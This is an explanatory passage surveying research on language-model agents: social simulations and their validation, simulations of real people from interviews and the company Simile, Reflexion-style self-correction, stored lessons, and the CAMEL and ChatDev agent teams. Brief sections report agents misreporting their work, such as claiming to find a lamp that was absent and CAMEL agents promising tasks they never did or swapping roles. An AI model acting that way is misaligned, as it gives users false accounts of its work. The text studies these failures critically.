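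Repeating the runs does not help if the agents are all too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that language models tend to behave like an "average persona". Fewer than half of the studies it reviewed explicitly examined how much their agents varied. Variation can determine what happens to a group. For example, a rumour may survive because a few people are very credulous. A simulation in which everybody is moderately sceptical would miss this, even if its average level of scepticism were accurate.

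### The right result from the wrong mechanism

Even if a simulation reproduced a human result, in many runs and with enough variety, it might do so in a different way from people. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers. Sliding one along the other adds two lengths, and because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*, the total length gives the product. The sticks get the right answer, but most people multiply differently and can make mistakes that the sticks never will, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

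A mechanism here is the set of parts and activities that brings a result about. A simulation that produces a result shows one way the result could arise, though there may be others. For example, a much simpler model of word of mouth later produced attendance numbers similar to those for Isabella's Valentine's Day party in Smallville.

Researchers can investigate the mechanism by changing the situation so that different mechanisms lead to different results. Bin Tareaf did this with a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People often refuse offers below about a third, even though they lose points by doing so. A model that does the same may be evaluating the offer or repeating a famous finding from its training data. In the altered game, a player who refuses receives 40 points, so anyone who wants the most points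 should refuse every offer below 40.

Only one of the 12 models, the only one trained to reason at length, set its limit at 40. Another, Qwen3-32B, had no clear limit in the original game. In the altered game it refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than refusing would have. That limit is close to the one people show in the original game, which suggests that the model was recalling the finding. A third model accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. The altered game has no human results to compare with, and people might not set their limit at exactly 40 either. But the test can distinguish between models that would look alike if a researcher only counted refusals.

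The mechanism behind a behaviour matters most when someone wants to use a simulation to test a new policy. For example, agents might pass on a rumour because their training has made them agreeable, while people might pass it on because it makes them angry. The rumour could spread equally fast in both groups, but a warning label could stop the agents, who readily follow instructions, and have no effect on the people.

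The cause may also lie outside the agents. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that the same population can behave very differently under another voting rule or recommendation algorithm. In Emergence AI's towns, only three of ten residents received credits at each vote. This rule might have caused some of the conflict there, and changing it while keeping the same models could test this.

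### Exploration, pilot studies and better checks

Many uses do not require an accurate simulation. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that their remaining problems are tractable. They suggest giving models more context about the people they represent and training them on social science data. Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* adds that researchers can use simulations to test assumptions cheaply and to estimate how many participants a study will need.

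One surprising run can be enough when a simulation is used for exploration. If simulated visitors to a stadium get stuck at an exit that the planners had overlooked, the planners can inspect that exit without knowing how likely the jam is. The designers who tried out *Social Simulacra* used its forums this way. The risk is that users are reassured when no problem appears, even though the agents may have behaved too politely to cause one.

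A pilot survey of simulated agents can underestimate how many participants a study needs if the agents' answers vary less than people's. The number needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance of people's answers. If the agents' answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, their variance is a quarter as large, and the estimate will be a quarter of the number needed. Researchers can avoid this by taking the variance from an earlier survey of people and using the agents to find confusing questions.

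Checks have also become more demanding. Bin Tareaf proposes three grades for a finding. It is exploratory if it appears in at least one model, and robust if it also holds across several model families when the wording, format and payoffs change. To be transferable to people, it must also match human data, and the agents' transcripts must fit the mechanism found in human experiments. In his own tests, the only robust finding was that agents who repeatedly meet in pairs come to agree on a shared name for something. The others were exploratory, and none of the findings was transferable. His results therefore support roughly the uses that Anthis and colleagues recommend.

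Despite their criticism, Larooij and Törnberg see one subject for which language models might be better than the older rule-based agents: how people's behavior changes when they name social patterns, tell stories about them and build institutions around them. An agent that follows a few fixed rules cannot take part in this, but one that uses language might.

Decisions about public policy call for stricter conditions. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) call for simulations to be validated by someone independent of whoever commissions them, and for published reports on how they were developed and used. They also want the people a simulation represents to be able to influence its design and contest its results. These conditions would be useful even if simulations became accurate. A good model of how a crowd leaves a stadium can help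 planners place the exits, but it can also help an attacker find where to cause the most harm.

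## Simulating particular people from their own accounts

Isabella Rodriguez exists only in Smallville, so any answer that suits her biography is good enough. A simulation of a real person can be plausible and still wrong. If a woman opposes the death penalty and her simulation answers in favor of it, the answer is wrong even if most people of her age and background would agree with it. Researchers can measure a simulation's accuracy by asking it and the person the same questions and counting how often the answers match.

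*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 adults in the United States from their own accounts. The first version used the language model GPT-4o. In November 2026, Park, Zou and colleagues published an extensive revision using Claude Opus 5.5, and its results differ from the first version's in several important ways.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

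In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which introduced itself as Isabella. Its script came from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview Americans about their lives. The interview began with the participant's life story and went on to family, work, health, money, religion and politics. Using an existing script kept the team from tailoring the interview to the tests that followed. After each answer, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up question, and it asked an average of about 82 per interview. It also kept short notes about the participant, much like the reflections in Smallville.

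Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits. They played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with another participant, and took part in five social science experiments. Repeating everything except the interview two weeks later showed how consistently people answer the same questions.

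The sample came from an opt-in online panel, with quotas to make it resemble the adult population. It matched the population well on race but included too few people without a high school diploma (2.3%, against a target of 10.6%).

Because a life story is hard to anonymise, participants agreed only to academic use of their data. For 25 years after the study, they can ask the team to delete it.

### A transcript in a prompt

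Each simulation is a single prompt containing the full interview transcript, up to four survey questions with their possible answers, and an instruction to answer as the person would. The simulated person has no town, daily plans or neighbours. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average, which fits easily into a modern context window, so the program doesn't need to retrieve memories. In experiments with several steps, the program adds to the prompt a description of what the simulated person has already seen and chosen.

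The GPT-4o version also gave the model "expert reflections", notes about the participant written from the viewpoint of various social sciences. The team left them out of the revision because they made no difference to the newer model's performance.

For comparison, the team also tested versions that received other information about the same person. One received only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party, and another received a short self-description. A third received the person's other survey answers, and a fourth received both those answers and the transcript. The program always removed the answers the model had to predict.

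### What normalised accuracy leaves out

The 2024 abstract reported that simulations reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

The simulations got only 69% of the answers right. The 85% figure is that accuracy, 68.85%, divided by 81.25%. The test also included 27 questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same form, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. In the revision, which leaves these questions out, the normalised accuracy of the GPT-4o simulations is 83%.

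There is a good reason to take people's inconsistency into account, because a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that people change at random. But dividing by the retest result makes weak predictions look good. Someone who knows nothing about a participant and always guesses the commonest answer is right 59.3% of the time. Dividing this by the retest agreement of 79.5% gives 75%. A more informative score measures how far a method gets from that guess towards the retest:

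progress = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

| Method | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predictions based only on a person's demographics are barely better than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview closes half the gap to the retest, and using the interview and survey together closes two thirds. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that the team trained further on participants' answers. Its results show that prompting does not extract all the useful information from the interviews and surveys, but fine-tuning first requires a large set of human answers.

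The retest is not a strict upper limit either. If someone answers "yes" at random nine times out of ten, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 110%. The published personality results show a similar problem. The simulations with interview and survey data have a seemingly perfect normalised correlation of 1.00, but they miss people's trait scores by an average of 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 when people retake the test. The revision's main text gives the raw figures beside the retest, so readers can see such gaps.

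### What the interview adds

In the 2024 version, the team concluded that interviews give a model more information about a person than surveys do. In the revision, interviews and surveys perform nearly equally on the GSS, at 69.4% and 69.3%. This is probably mainly because the survey-based model now receives more of each person's answers. In 2024 the team removed all answers in the same category as the question, but in the revision they removed only the answers being predicted. A model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage may therefore be given their view of sex between teenagers. For most questions, the interview contains nothing so closely related, so matching the survey is a respectable result.

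To see how the model used the interviews, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 200 transcripts for answers to the 150 remaining GSS questions. On average, participants had stated 10.5% of their answers outright and stated or implied 41.4%. One said they had been "on disability for about 17 years", which implies that they have no supervisor at work. For questions about political attitudes, participants had stated or implied only 26% of their answers. The interview still improved accuracy by about five percentage points on questions that the transcript gave no clear basis for answering.

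When the team randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth still came from a conversation that had covered every topic, so this does not mean that a 24-minute interview would be enough.

The first version also reported that interviews reduced differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. The revision supports this less clearly. With demographics alone, the gap between the best and worst predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points. The interview reduced it to 6.9, a change small enough to be due to chance, and adding the survey reduced it to 5.2. The gap between racial groups was larger with the interview (3.6 points) than with demographics alone (1.8).

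### Economic games and exaggerated effects

None of this information helped predict what people did with money. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and survey. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds. The fine-tuned model reached 0.24, but it did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

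The transcripts gave the model some basis for inferring a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases. Even a relevant remark may not help much, since people who describe themselves as generous do not always share their $5. The simulations also came closer than people did to the choices that earn the most money, and giving the model more information about the person did not correct this.

The revision measures seven other distortions, and the interview and survey roughly halved each of them without removing any. Three of them show what remains:

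| Measure | People | Demographics | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The second row means that a simulated conservative holds conservative views on more subjects than a real one does. A pollster who counted only correct answers would miss this error, which would make the electorate look more divided than it is.

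The inflated effects in the third row are another reason a simulated pilot study can lead researchers to recruit too few participants. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

The simulations were better at ranking the five experiments by the size of their effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and human effects. The 2024 version reported 0.98, but that figure depended heavily on one experiment with an effect size of 9.45, while the other four were below 1. The largest human effect in the revision is 0.90, so the new correlation is more credible, although it still comes from only five experiments.

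### Tests by other researchers

A team at Columbia University built simulations called digital twins from more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Results from an early test were similar to those on the GSS. The twins got 72% of held-out answers correct, or 88% after dividing by the rate at which people matched their own answers on a retest. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) then tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they represented, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

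These results are compatible because a twin can get many answers right by choosing what most people choose, but this does not help it tell one person from another. The new studies also covered subjects further from the original questions. Park and colleagues accept that self-reports are useful mainly for related questions. For example, they say an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting to predict how people exercise.

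The Columbia team also found that digital twins were not individual enough, and the revision repeats that test with 200 participants. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time, but agreed 75% of the time with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations given interview and survey data agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Rich accounts can therefore make a simulation resemble its particular person, at least on the GSS.

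Predicting how someone's views will change is a harder task. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models simulated each participant using demographic and personality data and the same comments.

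When given a participant's real starting view, five of the six models showed no systematic error in either direction. Their individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average on a five-point scale. The views they predicted changed more often than people's real views did, but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. Without the real starting views, all six failed, and the demographic and personality data did not consistently help.

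Even if every person in a simulation with many rounds begins with a real view, the second round starts from views that the model produced in the first. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk "simulation drift". The GSS tests avoid it because each prompt starts again from what the person actually said.

### Simile

Park co-founded the company Simile in 2025 with Lainie Yallen and two of his co-authors on the interview study, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang. It sells access to simulated people, mainly for market research. Index Ventures led its first large investment, of $100 million, in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026). Simile raised another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). Its clients include Deloitte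 and CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health company that used 400,000 "agentic twins" to study why patients do not take their medicine.

Simile's head of product told the newspaper that its responses are between 85% and 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and population. Dina (2026) points out in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that these figures are the company's own. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how Simile calculates accuracy. If 85% were a normalised accuracy on the GSS, it would be only about 40% of the way from the score for always guessing the most common answer to the score for people's own retest. If it measures how closely the totals for a whole group match, it is little evidence of accuracy for individuals.

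The interview study supports the general method but does not test Simile's product. Park and colleagues state that nobody has used the study's interviews or simulations commercially and that the terms of consent rule this out. They also disclose their financial interest in Simile and say they designed the study and collected the data before founding the company. They revised the paper after founding it, but several of the changes make the results less flattering, which counts in the revision's favour.

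Simile's twins may also be based on much less information per person. AI CERTs, a training company's website, describes a CVS Health paper in which 2.9 million survey answers informed the 400,000 twins, or about seven answers each. The study used a two-hour interview and more than 200 survey answers per person. The site reports up to 95% agreement with past CVS findings, which is only the best case.

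The polling company Gallup is carrying out the most relevant outside check. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel, which it recruits by random sampling. The simulated answers were similar enough to the panel's for Gallup to continue, and were closest on subjects related to the interviews, but the article gives no figures. Simile already calls its platform based on this panel "empirically validated", a stronger claim than Gallup makes.

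Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published estimates of public opinion. It plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions become less related to what the interviews covered and as the interviews get older. Both effects matter to Simile's clients, who often want to know how people will react to a product that did not exist when the interviews took place.

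## Reflexion and learning from written self-criticism

A simulated person has to behave like somebody in particular, while many other agents built on language models only have to finish a task, such as writing a program or finding an object in a house. One way to improve these task agents is to have the model write down what went wrong and then try again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. It appeared in March, shortly before the Smallville paper, and neither design is based on the other. Both papers use the term "reflection" for storing a model's conclusions as text, but the designs have little else in common.

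| | Reflection in Smallville | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Enough important events have accumulated | An attempt at a task has failed |
| Input | Recent and retrieved memories | The failed attempt, its score and earlier notes |
| Output | General conclusions, with pointers to evidence | A note on what went wrong and what to try next |
| Purpose | Believable behaviour | Success at the next attempt |

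### How the loop works

Reinforcement learning usually improves a model by adjusting its parameters, also called weights. Reflexion leaves the weights alone and changes only the prompt. It has three parts, which can all run on the same language model:

1. The actor attempts the task, which produces a record τ of its actions and the responses to them.
2. The evaluator gives the attempt a score *r*. It can be ordinary code, a comparison with the correct answer, or another call to a language model.
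3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model writes a note *s* about the mistake and a better plan.

The program adds the note to a small memory *M*, and the actor starts the task again with the notes in its prompt. For attempt number *t*:

τₜ = actor(task, *M*ₜ)

*r*ₜ = evaluator(τₜ)

*s*ₜ = reflection(τₜ, *r*ₜ, *M*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = the newest notes among *M*ₜ and *s*ₜ

The memory usually holds one to three notes. With a limit of three, the fourth note replaces the first. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries.

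In Reflexion, the agent writes a note because a score alone contains little information. If an agent fails after 30 actions, the score doesn't show which action was the mistake. Conventional reinforcement learning needs many attempts to identify it, whereas a language model can suggest an explanation after one, though that explanation may be wrong.

### Two attempts at one household task

ALFWorld is a set of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In one task, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1, which also had a lamp. It took the mug, went to desk 2 to look for a lamp, and wrote that it had found one, although desk 2 had none. It tried twice to use the lamp, and each time the simulator returned "Nothing happens".

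In its note, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first next time. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and completed the task.

The first attempt failed because the agent tried to use the lamp at the wrong desk. The order of the search was not really the problem, since the agent took the mug first in the successful attempt too. Shinn and colleagues present the agent's note as a corrected plan, but the lamp's location was the useful part. An agent can therefore succeed after writing a note even if the note's explanation is wrong.

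### The 2023 results

The ALFWorld agent ran on GPT-3, and the other results in this table come from GPT-4.

| Test | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions, agent searches Wikipedia | 39% | 51% |
| HotpotQA, relevant text supplied | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python programs | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60% | 68% |
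| MBPP, Python programs | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust programs | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The baselines allowed different numbers of attempts. In ALFWorld, both agents could start again after a failure. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the agent with notes kept solving more tasks over 12 trials, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. On HotpotQA, the Reflexion agent retried each question until it had failed three times in a row. The baseline never succeeded on a retry after failing a question the first time. For programming, the baseline wrote a single program, while the Reflexion agent could revise its program before submitting it. The doubled score on LeetCode means that the Reflexion agent solved six problems and the baseline three.

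In WebShop, a simulated online store with 100 shopping requests, the team stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. The task requires varied searches, and the notes did not help the agent produce them. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

### When an agent's own tests are wrong

HumanEval and MBPP use hidden tests to check whether a program is correct. The agent cannot see these tests, so the model writes up to six of its own, and the agent submits its program once they all pass.

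Suppose the task is to find the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model's program ignores the word "distinct". For the list 5, 5, 3, it returns 5 instead of 3. If the model's own test also lists 5 as the correct answer, the program passes, the loop ends and the agent submits a wrong answer. Among MBPP Python programs that passed the agent's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues use this difference to explain why Reflexion lowered the score on MBPP.

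A correct program can also fail because a test is wrong. Of the MBPP Python programs that failed the agent's tests, 59% were correct. The model may then break working code, or it may identify the test as wrong and leave the code alone. Shinn and colleagues therefore consider rejecting a correct program less harmful than passing an incorrect one.

They also removed parts of the method on the 50 hard Rust problems. With tests but no written notes, the agent solved 60%, the same as the baseline. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs without knowing whether they already worked. A difference of eight percentage points is only four problems, but the second result fits the main objection later raised against the method.

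### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that models rarely improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Several earlier experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so a model could never change a right answer into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision, with and without using the correct answer in this way.

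| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with correct answers as a check | Revised, without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Learning that an answer is wrong is also a hint, especially on a multiple-choice question, where it rules out an option.

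Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that depend on such help. The criticism applies fully to HotpotQA, where the program compared every attempt with the correct answer, because anyone who already has that answer doesn't need the agent. It applies much less to programming, because developers ordinarily run programs to check them, and Huang and colleagues recommend using this check. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Reflexion's gains depend on feedback from outside the model, and without tests its score on the Rust problems fell below the baseline.

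Newer models can sometimes correct themselves without such feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers. The clearest gains came on logic puzzles that require choosing true or false for each variable so that a whole formula is true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, only two of the five models improved significantly. The study compared revision with a single answer, not with several independent ones, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

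Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on up to three benchmarks each, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations. The change in accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate

Here *a* is the share of first answers that are right, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. If half its first answers are right, revision adds 14 percentage points. If 95% are right, revision subtracts 0.4 points, because there are few errors to correct. A strong model therefore needs a very low harm rate for revision to help.

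The 2023 title is too sweeping for 2026 models, but the problem Huang and colleagues identified remains wherever a model can't tell whether its answer is right.

### Feedback that does not explain the failure

Outside feedback is not always enough either, as WebShop had already shown. *Honest Lying* searched the original Reflexion logs for tasks on which at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. Among tasks that needed notes, this happened on 17% in HumanEval, 32% in ALFWorld and 82% in WebShop. In HumanEval, a failed test identifies the case that went wrong, while ALFWorld and WebShop report only that the attempt failed. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

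On the 16 ALFWorld tasks with repetitive notes, none of the 121 notes mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator displayed the correct task at the start of every attempt.

The researchers then ran the 16 tasks again without any notes. The agent solved two of them on its first attempt, though it had needed seven and eight attempts with notes. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad notes were not its only problem. In another version, ordinary code picked out the commands that had failed and put them in the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that mentioned the right object rose to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

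A partly correct diagnosis of a failure may not help an agent avoid repeating it. *BenchTrace* (2026) found that agents were better at this if they had recognised the failure, located the step where it happened and explained it correctly. Agents that located the step but explained the failure wrongly did worse than the rest.

### Stored lessons that preserve mistakes

Reflexion's notes help with repeated attempts at one task. Many later systems also apply lessons to other tasks, so a bad lesson can do more damage.

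*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and retry, which still recommends the forbidden payment. In simulated customer service for a shop, 22% of the lessons that agents drew from their own attempts endorsed a mistake in this way. The share fell to 5% when two models had to approve every lesson a third drew from several attempts, but the two reviewing models also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

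To test what these lessons do, the team then chose new tasks for which the program had retrieved a bad lesson, and ran them with the lesson in place, removed or corrected.

| Lesson in the prompt | Agent repeated the mistake | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The results show that a bad lesson can be worse than none, and that a correct one is better than either. Each version had 60 runs, all on tasks chosen because a bad lesson had turned up, so the results don't measure how often such lessons cause harm in general.

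Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can follow a bad rule, leave a record of the resulting actions and later derive the same rule from that record. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a harmful-looking ancestor were more likely to look harmful themselves. A lesson looked harmful if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it, which could also happen if the lesson tends to come up on hard tasks. This association therefore does not prove that errors pass from one lesson to the next.

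Their remedy is to keep the records of past attempts, write fresh advice for each task, and discard it afterwards. With Llama-4-Scout, this agent solved 54.7% of new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 26.7% when it stored the advice for reuse. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller (96.0% compared with 92.7%).

The same study tests Reflexion as a baseline with three open models. Averaged over nine combinations of model and benchmark, Reflexion solved 52.9% of new tasks, compared with about 41% for an agent without memory and 59.9% for the agent with temporary advice. Reflexion beat the agent without memory even on WebShop, with all three models. Reflexion still helps, but keeping the raw records and reinterpreting them seems to work better.

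### Repeating a call that has just failed

Most agents keep a running transcript while they work. When a tool call fails, such as a command to create a calendar event, the program adds the call and its error message to the transcript so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this can instead make the model more likely to repeat it. Among four possible next calls, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases.

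To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained, and the presence of the failed call accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to copy text already in the prompt.

This explains why some obvious remedies failed. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no real difference. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model then received the same prompt that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A Reflexion note can work the same way if it describes the mistake without quoting the failed command.

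Gumaan tested only six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger ones copied less. Stronger models also seem to get stuck less often. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that loops of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of a coding agent's failures with GPT-4, and for less than 4% with recent models. The figures come from different sets of programming tasks, so the size of the drop is approximate.

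### Building the loop into training

Coding agents have kept the best-supported part of Reflexion, which is running the program and using the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats testing and retrying as the basic loop, and Reflexion as an extension in which the agent writes a diagnosis between attempts. However, it gives the HumanEval baseline as 67% instead of the 80.1% that Shinn and colleagues measured, which makes Reflexion's gain look more than twice as large.

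Much of the rest has moved into training. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1 came to check its own work and backtrack within a single long answer. These habits emerged because reinforcement learning rewarded good results, not because developers taught them directly. A model like this can correct some mistakes before it submits anything, whereas Reflexion starts only after an attempt has failed.

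Other researchers train the whole loop. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection and tries again. The training rewards good attempts and useful reflections, then teaches the model to produce the successful behaviour directly. *R³L* (2026) uses a similar cycle. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the second attempt scored higher than the first 73.9% of the time in ALFWorld but only 36.5% of the time in WebShop, the environment where Reflexion had failed in 2023.

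A third approach keeps the lessons in words but makes them more general. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses a "reflector", a model that reads records of an agent's attempts along with the instructions the agent followed. The reflector identifies how the instructions contributed to the failures and rewrites them for future tasks.

Written lessons are easier to fix than trained ones. A developer can read a bad note and delete or correct it, as Zhu and colleagues did in their experiment, but can't remove a mistake from a model's weights by deleting a sentence.

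## Teams of role-playing agents, from ChatDev to AgentVerse

An agent that criticises its own work, as in Reflexion, may overlook the same mistake twice. If a task is divided among several agents, one can check another's work. Each is a role-playing agent, a language model prompted to act as, say, a programmer or tester. Smallville's characters had jobs too, but little depended on how well they did them. If a programmer in a software team misunderstands the design, the finished program may not work.

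ChatDev, a simulated software company, and AgentVerse, a general system for assembling teams, both appeared in the summer of 2023 and share several authors at Tsinghua University. Both papers cite Smallville, but neither copies its design. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites it as evidence that language models can play roles and use memory, while *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) cites the social behaviour that emerged among its characters. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, lists a "Memory Stream", Park and colleagues' term, among ChatDev's mechanisms. However, the memory that Qian and colleagues describe holds the current conversation and the results of earlier ones, with no scores for recency, importance or relevance.

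ChatDev took much more from CAMEL, a system in which two agents work on a task by talking to each other.

### CAMEL's pairs

Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) designed *CAMEL* so that agents could finish a task without a person guiding every step. In their main example, a user wants a program that trades on the stock market and chooses two roles, a stock trader and a Python programmer. A language model first makes the idea more specific, for instance a program that trades based on social media comments about a stock. The trader then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer answers each with a solution. People write only the opening prompts, and then the agents prompt each other. Li and colleagues call this "inception prompting".

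Such conversations went wrong in four ways. Sometimes the programmer began giving orders and the trader obeyed. Sometimes the programmer merely repeated the instruction, or promised to do something and then didn't do it. The two could also go on thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely, in some cases even after noting that they were stuck.

The prompts include rules such as "Never flip roles!", and the program ends a conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, if three rounds pass without an instruction, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit also controls the cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length.

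In a test on 100 tasks, people preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of comparisons and a single answer from GPT-3.5 in 10.4%. CAMEL's agents also ran on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 condensed their conversation into the solution that people saw. Some people may have preferred GPT-4's writing to GPT-3.5's, so the result is weak evidence that the conversation between agents improved the solutions.

### ChatDev's chain of conversations

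ChatDev extends the paired conversation into a chain. It divides software development into design, coding and testing. It then splits coding into writing a first draft and completing it, and testing into reviewing the code and running it. Each step is a conversation between an instructor and an assistant, with prompts adapted from CAMEL.

Suppose a user asks for Gomoku, the five-in-a-row board game that Qian and colleagues use as their sample request. The details below are invented, but the steps and the kinds of error come from their paper.

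1. The chief executive and the chief technology officer discuss the design. They agree on a Python program for two players, with a window that shows the board.
2. The programmer receives this decision and writes the code, but leaves a placeholder where the program should check for five in a row.
3. In the completion step, the programmer replaces the placeholder with working code.
4. The reviewer reads the code without running it and notices that it ignores diagonal rows. The programmer adds them.
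5. The tester runs the program, which stops because the code uses a module it never imported. The programmer adds the missing line, and the window opens.

A step ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged or after ten rounds. The program then passes on only the result, such as the design decision or the current code:

first prompt of a new phase = fixed instructions for the phase + results of all earlier phases

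This keeps the prompts short but discards the reasons for a decision. If the executives had rejected a computer opponent because the user wanted to play with a friend, the programmer would receive only the words "two players". A later suggestion to add a computer opponent might then seem like an improvement.

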